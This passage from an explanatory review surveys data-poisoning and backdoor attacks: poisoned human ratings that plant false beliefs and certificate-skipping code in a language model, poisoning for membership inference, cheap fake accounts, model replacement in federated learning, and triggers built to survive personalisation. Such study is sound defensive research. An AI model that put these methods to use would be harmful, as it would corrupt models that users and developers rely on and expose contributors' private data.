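which is largest at $p = 0.5$. An answer that the model never gives can't earn a rating, and one that it always gives has nothing left to gain.

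Hillel and colleagues tested this on a model with 7 billion parameters, using 2,000 ratings, 200 of them from the attacker. On multiple-choice questions that didn't mention a coin, the model chose the false statement about wags 51% of the time, up from 5%. The figure rose to 65% when the attacker also added the question "What is a Wag?" to the end of each coin-flip prompt. The model's score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed. In a similar test with false financial news, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate of false answers from 34% to 73%. The researchers suspect that ordinary ratings do little to cancel the poison because they concern other topics and push the parameters in unrelated directions.

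The effect was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. With up to 5,000 ratings, as many as 40% of them poisoned, it reverted to what it had learned earlier about wags and the stock market. Even with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, false statements appeared in only 16% of its answers. Insecure program code was easier to plant. After the attack with 200 poisoned ratings, 60% of the programs the model wrote skipped the check that a website's security certificate is genuine. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favor something it has already learned than to make it contradict what it has learned. The results also depended on the training method. With a common alternative that learns from pairs of answers, the effect on multiple-choice questions was only about 11%, which they call comparable but which looks a good deal smaller. They also couldn't test the safeguards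 that commercial chatbots may have.

### Making the model reveal other people's data

Poisoning can also expose volunteers' private data. Tramèr and colleagues used corrupt samples to find out what honest contributors had put into the pool. In the simplest version, the attacker already has a sample and wants to know whether it was used in training. In a medical study, the answer alone could reveal that someone has the disease being studied.

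To find out whether a sample was in the training set, an attacker can plant several copies of it with the same false label. The model learns that label, but a correctly labelled original, if there is one, noticeably raises the probability the model gives the correct label. For one photograph of a ship, unpoisoned models gave the label "ship" more than 99.9% probability whether or not they had trained on the photograph, so nobody could tell the two cases apart. After 16 mislabelled copies were added, the probability was between 0.4% and 28.5% for models that had trained on the original and at most 2.4% for those that hadn't. An attacker who sees 10% can therefore be fairly sure that the photograph was in the training set.

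In a test on 250 photographs, adding eight mislabelled copies of each to the training data raised the share of training photographs that the attacker could identify as part of that data from 7% to 59%, with one false alarm for every 1,000 photographs outside the training set. The attack had the greatest effect on typical photographs, which are normally the safest. For the 5% that were hardest to detect without poisoning, four copies of each raised the detection rate from 0.1% to 43%. The attacker doesn't need an exact copy, since a similar-looking photograph worked almost as well.

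Secrets in text are harder to extract because the attacker has to recover the secret itself. Tramèr and colleagues trained small language models on about 3 million tokens from Wikipedia, into which they had inserted a passage ending in a random six-digit number. To find the number, an attacker can have the model score all million possibilities and try the most likely ones first. This took a median of 9,018 guesses. The researchers then planted 64 copies of the passage with a row of zeros in place of the number. The model learned to predict zeros there, which made the real number stand out and cut the median to 230 guesses.

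That result also depended on the attacker choosing the passage that came before the secret and making it hard to predict. An attacker might be able to do this in a chat by sending someone a message just before they type a password, but that is a strong assumption. When the attacker knew the passage but couldn't choose it, the 64 copies cut the number of guesses by a factor of about 3.5. In both cases the attacker also trained comparison models without the secret, to see which numbers were likely anyway.

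Both attacks require only the ability to query the finished model, which every user can download in the two-stage design. Encrypting the volunteers' uploads doesn't help, because the information leaks through the model. Training with differential privacy would help, because it limits how much any one sample can affect the model. The danger is even greater when only two parties pool their data, as two hospitals might. Tramèr and colleagues simulated a dishonest partner who supplied half the data and gave all of it the same label. This attacker could identify half of the other partner's samples with a false-alarm rate of 3%, compared with 24% without poisoning.

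### Turning one attacker into many contributors

A developer can limit how much each contributor adds to the pool, but one person can get around the limit by opening many accounts (a Sybil attack).

Fake contributors can have even more influence when the system protects privacy by adding noise. Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, studied systems in which each phone randomly alters its answer before sending it, so that nobody can be sure what its owner really said. The collector then corrects for the noise. Suppose the collector wants to know which emoji is each person's favourite. In one such scheme, at one privacy setting, an honest phone says "yes" to its owner's favourite half the time and to every other emoji 27% of the time. The collector subtracts the expected 27% from the share of "yes" answers and divides the remainder by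 0.23, the gap between the two rates. A fake phone can skip the randomness and say "yes" to ten chosen emojis every time. For each of them, it then counts as much as

$$\frac{1-0.27}{0.23} \approx 3.2$$

honest fans. In experiments with this kind of crafted answer, fake users making up 5% of the total pushed ten randomly chosen items into the top 15. These systems count answers and don't train a model, so the numbers don't transfer directly. But stronger privacy settings add more noise, which the collector has to correct for with a larger multiplier, and that gives each fake account more weight.

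Fake accounts are cheap. Many services ask new users to confirm a code sent to a phone number, but sellers will receive the code for a fee. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced an index that tracks the price of these verifications for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. According to the University of Cambridge, whose researchers built the index, the average price over the year to July 2025 was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers have to show photo identification.

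At the American price, 250 accounts cost $65, enough to send 250 corrupt samples even if each account may contribute only one. If a backdoor needs a fixed number of samples, that price stays the same however many honest people join. General damage costs more as the pool grows. To make up 5% of a pool with a million honest contributors, an attacker would need about 52,600 accounts, costing nearly $14,000. These sums cover only the phone check. The attacker still has to produce recordings that seem to come from different people and find a developer who accepts contributors without meeting them. The WISDM Lab supervised its recordings, so nobody could have taken part under two names.

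## What changes when devices send model updates instead of data?

A client in federated learning controls the update it sends, and the basic averaging rule sets no limit on the update's size. With the right values, a single client can overwrite the whole shared model in one round. Real systems can make this harder by limiting the size of updates and selecting clients at random. The remaining danger depends largely on how many clients an attacker can control, which researchers disagree about.

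### How one client can replace the model

The usual aggregation rule, federated averaging, weights each client's update by its number of samples. Suppose the server draws $K$ clients, and client $k$ has $n_k$ samples and returns the update $\Delta_k$, meaning its retrained parameters minus the ones it received. The shared model then changes from $w_t$ to

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k, \qquad n = \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k$$

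Suppose the activity app trains this way, with ten phones per round and 150 windows on each, so that every update has a weight of 0.1. The owner of one phone is an attacker who wants the model to label windows containing a double tap as "sitting". For simplicity, assume that a single parameter sets how much a double tap adds to the score for sitting, and that it starts at 0 and must reach 5 for the backdoor to work. The nine honest phones have recorded no double taps, so their updates don't change it. If the attacker retrains on corrupt windows until the parameter reaches 5 and sends the true difference, the shared parameter rises by only $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$. Multiplying the difference by ten and sending 50 raises it to 5.

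The multiplication works on every parameter at once. Let $X$ be the complete model the attacker wants. The attacker sends $10(X - w_t)$, and the server computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{10}\Big(10(X - w_t) + \sum_{\text{honest}} \Delta_k\Big) = X + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\text{honest}} \Delta_k$$

The old model cancels out, leaving the attacker's model plus a small correction from honest devices. That correction shrinks towards the end of training, when their updates are small.

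Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced this attack, called model replacement, in 2018. In general the attacker multiplies the update by the number of clients divided by the server's learning rate, which is 1 in the rule above. A client usually knows neither number and has to estimate the factor by trial, according to *SoK*, a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025). The attacker can also add a penalty during retraining that keeps the malicious model similar to an honest one, so that the update looks less odd.

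An attacker can also lie about how much data it has. The server gives more weight to clients with more data, but it never sees the data. If the attacker in the example claims 1,350 windows instead of 150 and the server accepts the claim, the attacker's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and it only needs to double its update. Giving every client the same weight, as Zhang and colleagues did in their tests, prevents this.

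### What wears the attack down

Clipping, which shrinks any update longer than a set limit, removes most of the benefit an attacker gets from multiplying their update. With a limit of 1, the attacker's update of 50 shrinks to 1 and moves the parameter by 0.1, so reaching 5 takes fifty rounds. Multiplying can also expose the attacker. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that it can significantly affect accuracy on ordinary inputs, and they advise against it for attackers who want to stay hidden.

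An attacker also has to wait for the server to select it. If the server draws 10 of 100 clients in each round, a lone attacker can expect to be selected only five times in fifty rounds.

Honest clients keep training the model between the attackers' turns and after the last one, which tends to erase the backdoor. In *DOPA*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025) let attackers take part during the first 50 rounds and followed the model until round 2,000. Two earlier attacks faded quickly once the attackers had stopped, although they used more malicious clients than the researchers' own attack. The double-tap example doesn't show this fading because honest updates don't change its one parameter. In a real network, the same parameters serve many kinds of input, so honest training gradually shifts the ones that the backdoor relies on. Neurotoxin, one of the two earlier attacks, tries to prevent this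 by changing only parameters that honest clients rarely change much.

A backdoor's fading helps users only if enough honest rounds follow the attack before the developer releases the model. If each round randomly selects 10 of 100 clients, a lone attacker has a 41% chance of being selected at least once in the last five rounds ($1 - 0.9^5$), and a backdoor planted then has little time to fade.

### Are false updates more powerful than false data?

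No ordinary set of windows would lead an honest phone to send an update of 50, so sending updates seems to give the attacker more power. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that in one family of systems it makes no difference to which models the attacker can reach. ("Byzantine" is the traditional term for participants who may behave arbitrarily.)

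The theorem concerns personalised federated learning, in which the system trains the shared model $w_S$ and a personal model $w_u$ for every user $u$ together. In its simplest form, training minimises

$$\sum_{u} \Big( L_u(w_u) + \lambda\,\lVert w_u - w_S\rVert^2 \Big)$$

$L_u$ is the personal model's loss on the user's own data, and the other term penalises the personal model's distance from the shared one. In the 2017 design, personal models never influenced the shared one, but here they influence it throughout training, which gives a dishonest user a way to steer the shared model.

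Farhadkhani and colleagues compare a user who sends false gradients with one who follows the protocol honestly but on invented data. Their theorem rests on four conditions:

- Every user's loss is convex, so it has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck.
- The learning rate stays constant.
- The penalty is the squared distance between the two models, the plain distance, or a smoothed version of the plain distance.
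- Any user who supplies enough honest data ends up with roughly the personal model they wanted, whatever data the others supply. The researchers call this "local PAC* learning", after the standard term "probably approximately correct".

If an attacker can steer the shared model to a target by sending false gradients that settle to a fixed value, then they can also bring it as close to that target as they like by inventing a dataset. The reverse also holds: if an invented dataset can bring the model that close to a target, false gradients of this kind can steer it there.

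A single parameter is enough to show the idea. With the squared penalty, the shared parameter settles at the average of the personal ones. Suppose ten honest users have so much data that their personal parameters stay at 1, and an eleventh user wants the shared parameter to be 3. That user's own parameter must then be 23, because

$$\frac{10 \times 1 + 23}{11} = 3$$

An attacker who can send false gradients sends those that a personal model with its parameter at 23 would produce. An attacker limited to data invents inputs, labels them as that model would, and supplies enough of them that the system learns 23 as this user's personal parameter. The fourth condition guarantees that this works. The exaggeration is the same as in model replacement, since $23 = 1 + 11 \times (3 - 1)$, but it is now hidden in the data.

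The theorem doesn't limit how much data the attacker may need. For linear regression, a single invented sample is enough, but its input has to grow in proportion to the number of users and its label in proportion to the square of that number, so a simple check for outliers could catch it. If the attacker uses samples of ordinary size, the number needed grows with the square of the number of users. In a test on handwritten digits, ten honest users held 6,000 images each, and the attacker wanted the shared model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attacker needed 2,000 invented images, a thirtieth of the honest total. However, these images had brightness values that no real picture could have, and a version with valid values needed far more images. A developer who accepts at most 150 windows from each volunteer could therefore make the attack impossible, even where the theorem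 holds.

The theorem generally doesn't cover neural networks with several layers, because swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the network's behaviour. There is therefore no single set of parameters that counts as the "model the user wanted" for the system to recover. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that the result essentially carries over when every layer except the last is frozen, provided the attacker can make inputs that produce any chosen values at the last layer. Fine-tuning that trains only the final classifier fits this case.

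Because of this equivalence, known limits on defences also apply to data poisoning. If $F$ of $N$ users are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee that the shared model's distance from the honest average stays below $F/(N-F)$ times the largest disagreement between two honest users. With 1 malicious user in 100, this limit is about 1% of the largest disagreement, and with 20 it is 25%. Once half the users are malicious, no guarantee of this kind is possible. An attacker can shift the model further when honest users disagree more, because the system can't distinguish a false preference from an unusual one.

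Experiments with neural networks give more mixed results. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences. In their tests on small colour photographs in ten classes, 4 of the 20 clients were malicious, and every client took part in every round. Averaged over the defences, the model classified 71% of the photographs correctly without an attack and 50% when malicious clients sent random noise as updates. For backdoors, however, the best attack on average was the simplest, in which malicious clients turned about a third of their images into ordinary backdoor samples and then trained honestly. It succeeded 74% of the time and left accuracy on ordinary images at 70%. Model replacement succeeded only 57% of the time and lowered accuracy to 63%. Zhang and colleagues think the elaborate attacks did worse because their settings need careful tuning for each dataset.

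False updates seem to help an attacker most when the goal is only to ruin the model. They help less with planting a backdoor, because data from honest users does little to prevent one anyway.

### How many clients can an attacker control?

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that research had exaggerated the danger to deployed systems. Many published attacks need about 20% of the clients. In a service with a million phones, an attacker would have to break into 200,000 of them and coordinate what they send, which the researchers considered far too expensive and too easy to detect. They concluded that only a tiny fraction of clients in a deployed system would ever be malicious, and that plain federated averaging would withstand them.

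Farhadkhani and colleagues objected that their theorem makes false gradients a realistic threat, because an attacker needs only false data, which people already produce in bulk on social media. This answers doubts about whether anyone can send harmful gradients, but it doesn't make it any easier for an attacker to control a large share of the clients.

Fake clients could be cheaper than hacked ones. At the American price for phone verification mentioned earlier, 200,000 accounts would cost $52,000. Each account would also need a running copy of the app, perhaps on an emulated phone, and the server can require proof that the device is genuine.

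In March 2026, Chen and colleagues examined the question of realism, starting with a survey of 14 software platforms for federated learning. All offer federated averaging, but only three list a defence against poisoning, in each case an aggregation rule such as Krum that discards updates unlike the rest. They also recorded which platforms list secure aggregation, a technique that hides individual updates from the server and so makes them hard to screen.

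| Platform | Developer | Intended use | Secure aggregation | Poisoning defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFF | Google | Simulation | No | None |
| FLUTE | Microsoft | Simulation | No | None |
| FATE | WeBank | Deployment | Yes | None |
| IBM FL | IBM | Deployment | Yes | Krum |
| MindSpore FL | Huawei | Deployment | Yes | None |
| PySyft | OpenMined | Deployment | No | None |
| FedLearner | ByteDance | Deployment | No | None |
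| FederatedScope | Alibaba | Both | No | Krum, Bulyan and others |
| PaddleFL | Baidu | Both | Yes | None |
| FedScale | University of Michigan | Simulation | Yes | None |
| FedML | University of Southern California | Both | Yes | None |
| FedLab | University of Electronic Science and Technology of China | Simulation | No | None |
| PFLlib | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Simulation | No | None |
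| Flower | University of Cambridge | Simulation | Yes | Krum, Bulyan |

Chen and colleagues conclude that industry has largely ignored the defences that researchers propose. The survey only partly supports this, because it lists what toolkits offer and a company may add its own protections. Also, six of the platforms are included only as simulators.

### The arithmetic of random selection

Many attack papers assume that a fixed number of malicious clients takes part in every round. Chen and colleagues show how strong this assumption is with an example in which the server draws 10 of 100 clients per round. They calculate that an attacker must control at least 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four malicious clients into a round.

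If the attacker controls $M$ clients and the server draws ten different ones, the chance of getting at least four malicious ones is

$$P(\text{at least 4}) = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{3} \frac{\binom{M}{j}\binom{100-M}{10-j}}{\binom{100}{10}}$$

This gives 98.9% for $M = 68$ and 99.1% for $M = 69$, so 69 clients are enough. The figure of 71 is correct if the server can draw the same client twice in one round. The difference is too small to affect the argument, although the choice of four clients does affect it.

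| Malicious clients among 100 | Chance of at least one in a round | Chance of at least four in a round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 42% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 67% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 90% | 11% |
| 69 | Almost 100% | 99.1% |

An attacker with a realistic number of clients has no practical chance of carrying out an attack that needs four of the ten updates. But if the attack needs only one, even a single malicious client will get regular opportunities.

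Their other example is an attack that lasts five rounds in a row. The chance that the server draws a particular client five times running is $0.1^5$, or 0.001%, which they call "almost impossible". This is true of a lone attacker, but with ten malicious clients, the chance that each of the five rounds includes at least one of them is about 13%.

In larger systems, luck matters much less. Suppose 1% of 50,000 clients are malicious and a server draws 500 clients at random each round. An average round then includes five malicious clients, and fewer than 1% of rounds include none. Random selection keeps any one phone from taking part often, but it doesn't reduce the attacker's overall share of the updates. The protection in a system with millions of phones comes from the difficulty of controlling even 1% of them.

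### Backdoors under more realistic conditions

Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks on plain federated averaging without any defence. They used 100 clients, with 10 taking part in each round, and varied the number of malicious clients from 1 to 10. Training ran for 2,000 rounds on two image datasets and for 500 rounds on two text and two tabular datasets. Four of the six attacks could run on text and tables. The researchers measured the average success rate over the last tenth of the rounds, and how much it fluctuated, because a backdoor that works in the final round may have failed a few rounds earlier.

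They compared two settings. In the idealised one, clients had similar data, equally fast devices and reliable connections. In the practical one, the mix of labels differed between clients, slow devices trained less, and some uploads failed.

Several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets under idealised conditions, but results varied widely under practical ones. On hospital records, only the EdgeCase attack stayed effective. It builds its backdoor from rare inputs that honest clients are unlikely to have. Neurotoxin, model replacement and an attack that splits the trigger among several clients all did much worse, regardless of how many of the ten possible malicious clients took part. On shopping records, the split-trigger attack did well with one particular number of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same number, which any developer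 would notice. Adding malicious clients sometimes made an attack less successful. Several attacks still had high success rates on photographs and both text datasets, however.

Chen and colleagues conclude that idealised tests substantially overstate the risk. Their evidence is good for tabular records but much weaker for images and text. The comparison also leaves the cause unclear. They attribute the gap to random selection as well as differences between clients, but the two settings as they define them differ only in the clients' data, devices and connections. The poor results for model replacement are also hard to interpret. That attack relies mostly on multiplying updates, which the study rules out as unrealistic, and the study doesn't specify what scaling it used instead.

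In the test, the attacker also controls a larger share of clients than Shejwalkar and colleagues would consider realistic. The lowest setting, one malicious client in 100, corresponds to a million malicious phones in a system with 100 million.

### One client, or many that never communicate

The attack by Qin and colleagues, also called DOPA, needs only one malicious client among 100, 10 of which take part in each round. The attacker knows nothing about the server's defences and sees only the models the server sends out. In tests on small photographs, with data that differed mildly between clients and plain averaging, the backdoor worked on 100% of triggered images over the ten rounds after the attack ended. The earlier attacks A3FL and Neurotoxin, also with one malicious client each, reached 99% and 0.8%. When the clients' data differed strongly, DOPA still reached almost 100%, while A3FL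 fell to 17%. Even strict clipping reduced DOPA's success only to 91%.

In DOPA, the attacker makes several copies of the current model, retrains each on different data with a different learning rate, and searches for a trigger pattern that fools all of them. The malicious client then makes backdoor samples with this pattern, trains on them for a few passes, and sends the resulting update without multiplying it. A client that could submit only data might do much the same if it could see the model during training.

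Part of this success may come from evasion rather than poisoning. A pattern optimised to fool several copies of a model may also fool the original before anyone has poisoned it. That would help explain why the backdoor still worked after 2,000 rounds under some defences. Testing the pattern on an unpoisoned model would separate the two effects.

The experiment started from an already trained model, and the lone client took part in about five of the 50 rounds, supplying a tenth of the average each time. In a system that draws 500 of 50,000 phones per round, one phone would take part in 1% of rounds and supply a five-hundredth of the average. Qin and colleagues also point out that their trigger is unlikely to occur naturally, so the attacker must be able to alter the inputs when the model is in use.

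In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) describe an attack that needs no coordination between phones. They imagine malware that spreads to many phones and poisons the updates on each one without contacting the others or a central server. On each phone, the malware computes an honest update and then pushes it in the opposite direction. The push must be large enough to do damage but small enough to pass as normal variation. Earlier attacks chose its size by comparing updates from several clients. XFED estimates it from how much the shared model, which every client receives, usually changes from round to round.

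This attack is untargeted. In a simulation with 50,000 clients, 20% of them malicious, and 500 drawn per round, it cut accuracy on handwritten characters from 71% to about 10% under plain averaging. In a smaller system for recognising digits, it got past several published defences with only 5% of the clients malicious. Mouri and colleagues therefore conclude that federated averaging alone cannot protect deployed systems.

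Their results show that malicious clients don't need to communicate, which removes one of the obstacles that Shejwalkar and colleagues described. But the attacker still has to infect the phones. In a service with a million users, 5% is 50,000 phones, and the malware must control each one deeply enough to intercept the training. Mouri and colleagues point to real malware that spread silently, but they don't show that any of it reached 5% of one app's users. For very large systems, the argument that attackers will control only a tiny fraction of the clients seems sound for untargeted attacks. It is less reassuring for backdoors, which need much less influence, although nobody in these experiments planted one with a fraction that small.

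Small projects don't have this protection. Each shared model in the 2017 experiment was built from 34 volunteers' data. If a developer had that many volunteers' phones send updates instead, one dishonest volunteer would make up 2.9% of the clients. With so few phones, the server might well use all of them in every round, as in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. The attacker could then send a malicious update in every round, including the last, without hacking or faking any phones.

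## Does retraining on the user's own data remove the poison?

Retraining can undo the effects of poison that the user's own data contradict, such as false labels for everyday movements. But it often leaves a backdoor in place, because the user's data normally don't contain the trigger that activates it. In experiments, even simple backdoors in a shared model often still worked in the personal models made from it, and backdoors designed to survive personalisation nearly always did.

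### What the user's data can correct

In the earlier example, two volunteers labelled 300 standing windows "sitting", and the other 247 standing windows had honest labels. About 55% of the standing windows therefore had false labels, so the shared model should give a typical standing window a probability of 0.55 for sitting and 0.45 for standing. Every new user starts with this mistake. When a user stands still and confirms it, the gradient step raises the standing constant by $0.55\eta$ and lowers the sitting constant by the same amount. At the phone's learning rate of 0.001, changing only these two constants would take about 190 steps to put standing ahead, or roughly ten passes through 20 standing windows. The real number should be smaller because the network's other parameters also move to fit the new labels.

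The hopeful argument is that this happens everywhere in the model, as the user's true labels pull the parameters away from the poisoned start.

Poison that makes the model worse overall can also do only limited harm to a user with plenty of data. In the 2017 experiment, a local model caught up with the personal one after about 160 labelled windows, so a user with that many could do without the shared model. The phone could also train both and keep whichever does better on held-out samples. The random labels in that experiment barely hurt the shared model, so they would be even less of a problem.

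However, retraining can correct only the mistakes that the user's data cover. If a user never confirms a standing window, their model may continue to confuse standing with sitting. If an attacker has taught the model to record a slow, shuffling walk as sitting, people who walk that way can correct it by answering the phone's prompts. Other users' models keep the flaw, but it rarely affects them.

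### Why a backdoor can remain

In the example of model replacement, a single parameter set how much a double tap adds to the score for sitting, and the attacker raised it from 0 to 5. Its gradient is the error in the output multiplied by the input:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_{\text{tap}}} = (p_{\text{sit}} - y_{\text{sit}})\, x_{\text{tap}}$$

Here $p_{\text{sit}}$ is the probability the model gives to sitting, $y_{\text{sit}}$ is 1 if the label is "sitting" and 0 otherwise, and $x_{\text{tap}}$ measures the double tap. In a window without a tap, $x_{\text{tap}}$ is 0, so the gradient is 0. A thousand correctly labelled windows without taps would leave the parameter at 5, except that the 2017 design includes a small penalty on large weights, which would shrink the parameter slightly at each step. Held-out samples can't reveal the problem, because they don't contain double taps either.

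A real network spreads a backdoor over many parameters, most of which also affect its output on ordinary inputs. Let $\ell_{\text{trig}}$ be the loss on triggered inputs, measured against the attacker's chosen label, so that a low value means a working backdoor. One gradient step on the user's clean data changes it by approximately

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{trig}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla \ell_{\text{trig}} \cdot \nabla \ell_{\text{clean}}$$

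The dot product multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. Training on the user's clean data weakens the backdoor if the dot product is negative, leaves it unchanged if it is zero, and strengthens it if it is positive.

Ordinary attacks leave to chance whether the backdoor's gradient and the clean task's gradient point in similar or opposing directions. In *Lurking in the shadows*, Lyu, Han and colleagues (2024) expect clean retraining to weaken such backdoors through catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while it trains on data that don't exercise it. Their attack, PFedBA, searches for a trigger whose gradient points the same way as the clean task's gradient.

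In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) take what looks like the opposite approach. They choose a trigger that changes the model's output on an input as much as possible, aiming to separate the backdoor from the main task so that honest updates hardly affect it. They want the product in the formula to be near zero, while Lyu and colleagues want it to be positive, and either would preserve the backdoor. However, Wang and colleagues optimise outputs rather than gradients, and their attack targets the shared model, not personal ones.

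### Retraining or sharing only some of the layers

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, showed that retraining on a user's own clean data can complete a backdoor. They studied transfer learning, in which a user retrains only the later layers of a finished model for a new task. Suppose the shared activity model has no label for cycling. An attacker alters its early layers so that a double tap produces the same internal features as cycling. Checking the shared model for wrong labels won't reveal the backdoor, because the label it targets doesn't exist yet. When a user adds "cycling" and trains the last layer on real rides, that layer learns to label those features as cycling, and the double tap starts to work. Retraining the early layers as well could break the link between the double tap and those features.

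Some forms of personalised federated learning divide the model in a similar way. Clients jointly train the layers that extract features, but each keeps a private classifier that the server never sees. In 2023, Zeyu Qin and colleagues compared these methods with ones that share the whole model, and found that sharing only part of it made personal models much more resistant to backdoors. This makes sense because the attacker can influence the features but not the private classifier that turns them into a label.

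The latent backdoor had already shown a way around this obstacle, and *You Can Backdoor Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) soon described another. It attributes the resistance to differences between the classifiers of malicious and honest clients. In its attack, a malicious client therefore keeps its own classifier fixed and trains only the shared layers on corrupt samples. The client also adds noise to its classifier during the attack to imitate the variety among honest clients' classifiers. Multi-Krum, a version of the Krum rule, was the best of six defences, but the paper still rates the attack a significant threat against it.

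Clients share even less in prototype-based federated learning, where they exchange prototypes, the average internal features of each class, instead of parameters. *BAPFL* (2025) reports that this method strongly resists conventional backdoors, since the attacker can no longer send parameters that link a trigger to a label. The paper also presents an indirect attack. Malicious clients send false prototypes that drive honest clients' features away from those of triggered inputs, and they adjust the trigger until its features resemble those of the target class.

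### Ditto and the pull of the shared model

Li, Hu and colleagues (2021) proposed *Ditto*, a method in which every user trains a separate personal model but pays a penalty for moving away from the shared one. The server first trains the shared model $w_S$ in the usual way. User $u$ then minimises

$$L_u(w_u) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert w_u - w_S\rVert^2$$

This resembles the objective that Farhadkhani and colleagues studied, except that here the personal models don't influence the shared one. The weight $\lambda$ controls how close the personal model stays to the shared model. At $\lambda = 0$ the user gets a local model, and at a very large $\lambda$ they get the shared model almost unchanged.

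A single parameter shows what this does to poison. Suppose the user's loss is lowest at $a$ and has curvature $h$ there, so that it equals $\frac{h}{2}(w_u-a)^2$ plus a constant. Setting the derivative of the whole objective to zero gives

$$w_u = \frac{h\,a + \lambda\, w_S}{h + \lambda}$$

If poison shifts the shared parameter, the personal parameter shifts by $\lambda/(h+\lambda)$ times as much. With $h = 1$, that is 9% of the shared shift for $\lambda = 0.1$, 50% for $\lambda = 1$ and 91% for $\lambda = 10$. A user who distrusts the shared model can therefore choose a small $\lambda$, but the personal model will then learn less from honest volunteers.

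For the double-tap parameter, however, the user's loss is flat and $h$ is 0. The fraction is then 1 for every $\lambda$ above zero, so the personal parameter equals the shared value the attacker set. Li and colleagues measured robustness mainly by honest users' accuracy under attack, which lowering $\lambda$ does improve. Their results therefore provide little evidence about backdoors, which don't change ordinary accuracy.

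### How often backdoors remained in experiments

Lyu and colleagues tested ten personalisation methods on four datasets: pictures of clothing, two sets of small photographs (one with 10 classes, the other with 100), and network traffic from household devices. Ten of the 100 clients were malicious, and the server picked ten clients at random in each round. Honest clients then personalised the model on clean data, and the researchers measured the attack success rate on these personal models.

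The table compares two of the six attacks for six of the methods. In the ordinary attack, malicious clients train on samples with a fixed trigger, while PFedBA optimises the trigger. The first figure in each pair is for the ordinary attack and the second is for PFedBA. Without any attack, the models gave the target label to at most 14% of triggered inputs.

| Personalisation method | Clothing | Photographs, 10 classes | Photographs, 100 classes | Network traffic |
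|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 50% / 97% | 44% / 99% | 82% / 100% | 93% / 100% |
| Ditto | 39% / 95% | 60% / 100% | 88% / 100% | 96% / 100% |
| pFedMe (another penalty on distance) | 19% / 99% | 83% / 99% | 45% / 99% | 74% / 100% |
| FedRep (private classifier) | 29% / 93% | 60% / 99% | 85% / 100% | 61% / 100% |
| Per-FedAvg (HF) (a shared model trained to adapt quickly) | 15% / 93% | 51% / 84% | 93% / 100% | 53% / 83% |
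| FedALA (a mix of shared and earlier personal models) | 53% / 100% | 93% / 99% | 96% / 100% | 90% / 100% |

Fine-tuning the whole model is closest to the 2017 design. Even the ordinary backdoor still worked on 44% to 93% of triggered inputs after this fine-tuning. The 93% comes from the network traffic data, which is the most similar to the activity data because each sample is a list of 115 numbers and the model is a small fully connected network. However, clients fine-tuned that model for only one pass through their data, compared with five for the photographs.

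These figures give the attack's success rate only after personalisation, so they don't show how much fine-tuning lowered it. A low rate could also mean that the shared model never learned the backdoor. Model replacement, for example, reached only 11% on clothing after fine-tuning, although the malicious clients multiplied their updates by 20.

Keeping the classifier private lowered the ordinary backdoor's success rate on clothing and network traffic compared with fine-tuning the whole model, but not on either set of photographs. The advantage that Zeyu Qin and colleagues found therefore seems to depend on the data or the attack. No method in the table kept the ordinary backdoor's success rate below 45% on all four datasets.

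### Triggers designed to outlast retraining

PFedBA searches for a trigger pattern within a fixed patch of the input. In the first round of the attack, the malicious clients adjust the pattern until the current model already tends to give triggered inputs the target label. They then adjust it further, in that round and every later one, to minimise the distance between the two gradients,

$$\lVert \nabla \ell_{\text{trig}} - \nabla \ell_{\text{clean}} \rVert$$

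The square of this distance is $\lVert\nabla \ell_{\text{trig}}\rVert^2 + \lVert\nabla \ell_{\text{clean}}\rVert^2 - 2\,\nabla \ell_{\text{trig}}\cdot\nabla \ell_{\text{clean}}$. It can become small because the gradients point the same way, in which case the user's training reinforces the backdoor, or because both gradients are close to zero. In the second case, the model already gives the attacker's label to triggered inputs and the right label to clean ones, so retraining should change little.

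Once they have the pattern, the malicious clients add it to a quarter of their samples, change the labels and train normally, with no need to manipulate their updates. A volunteer who can only submit data could do something similar by downloading one version of the shared model, optimising a trigger against it and contributing corrupt samples to the next version. None of these studies tested how well a trigger would work after such a long gap between versions.

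PFedBA's success rate was above 80% for every personalisation method and dataset, and stayed above 70% on the clothing and ten-class photograph datasets when only 5% of the clients were malicious. PFedBA also withstood defences that stopped simpler attacks. When clients fine-tuned the whole model on the clothing dataset and the server used Multi-Krum, the ordinary backdoor's success rate fell to 10.5%, no higher than without an attack, while PFedBA's reached 98%. Users can try to clean their own copy with Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it. This cut the ordinary attack's success rate to 21%, but PFedBA's only to 77%.

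Part of this success may be evasion, as with DOPA, but evasion can't easily explain all of it. When Lyu and colleagues left out the gradient matching and optimised the trigger only to produce the target label, the attack's success rate on clothing with private classifiers fell from over 87% to under 27% against two server defences.

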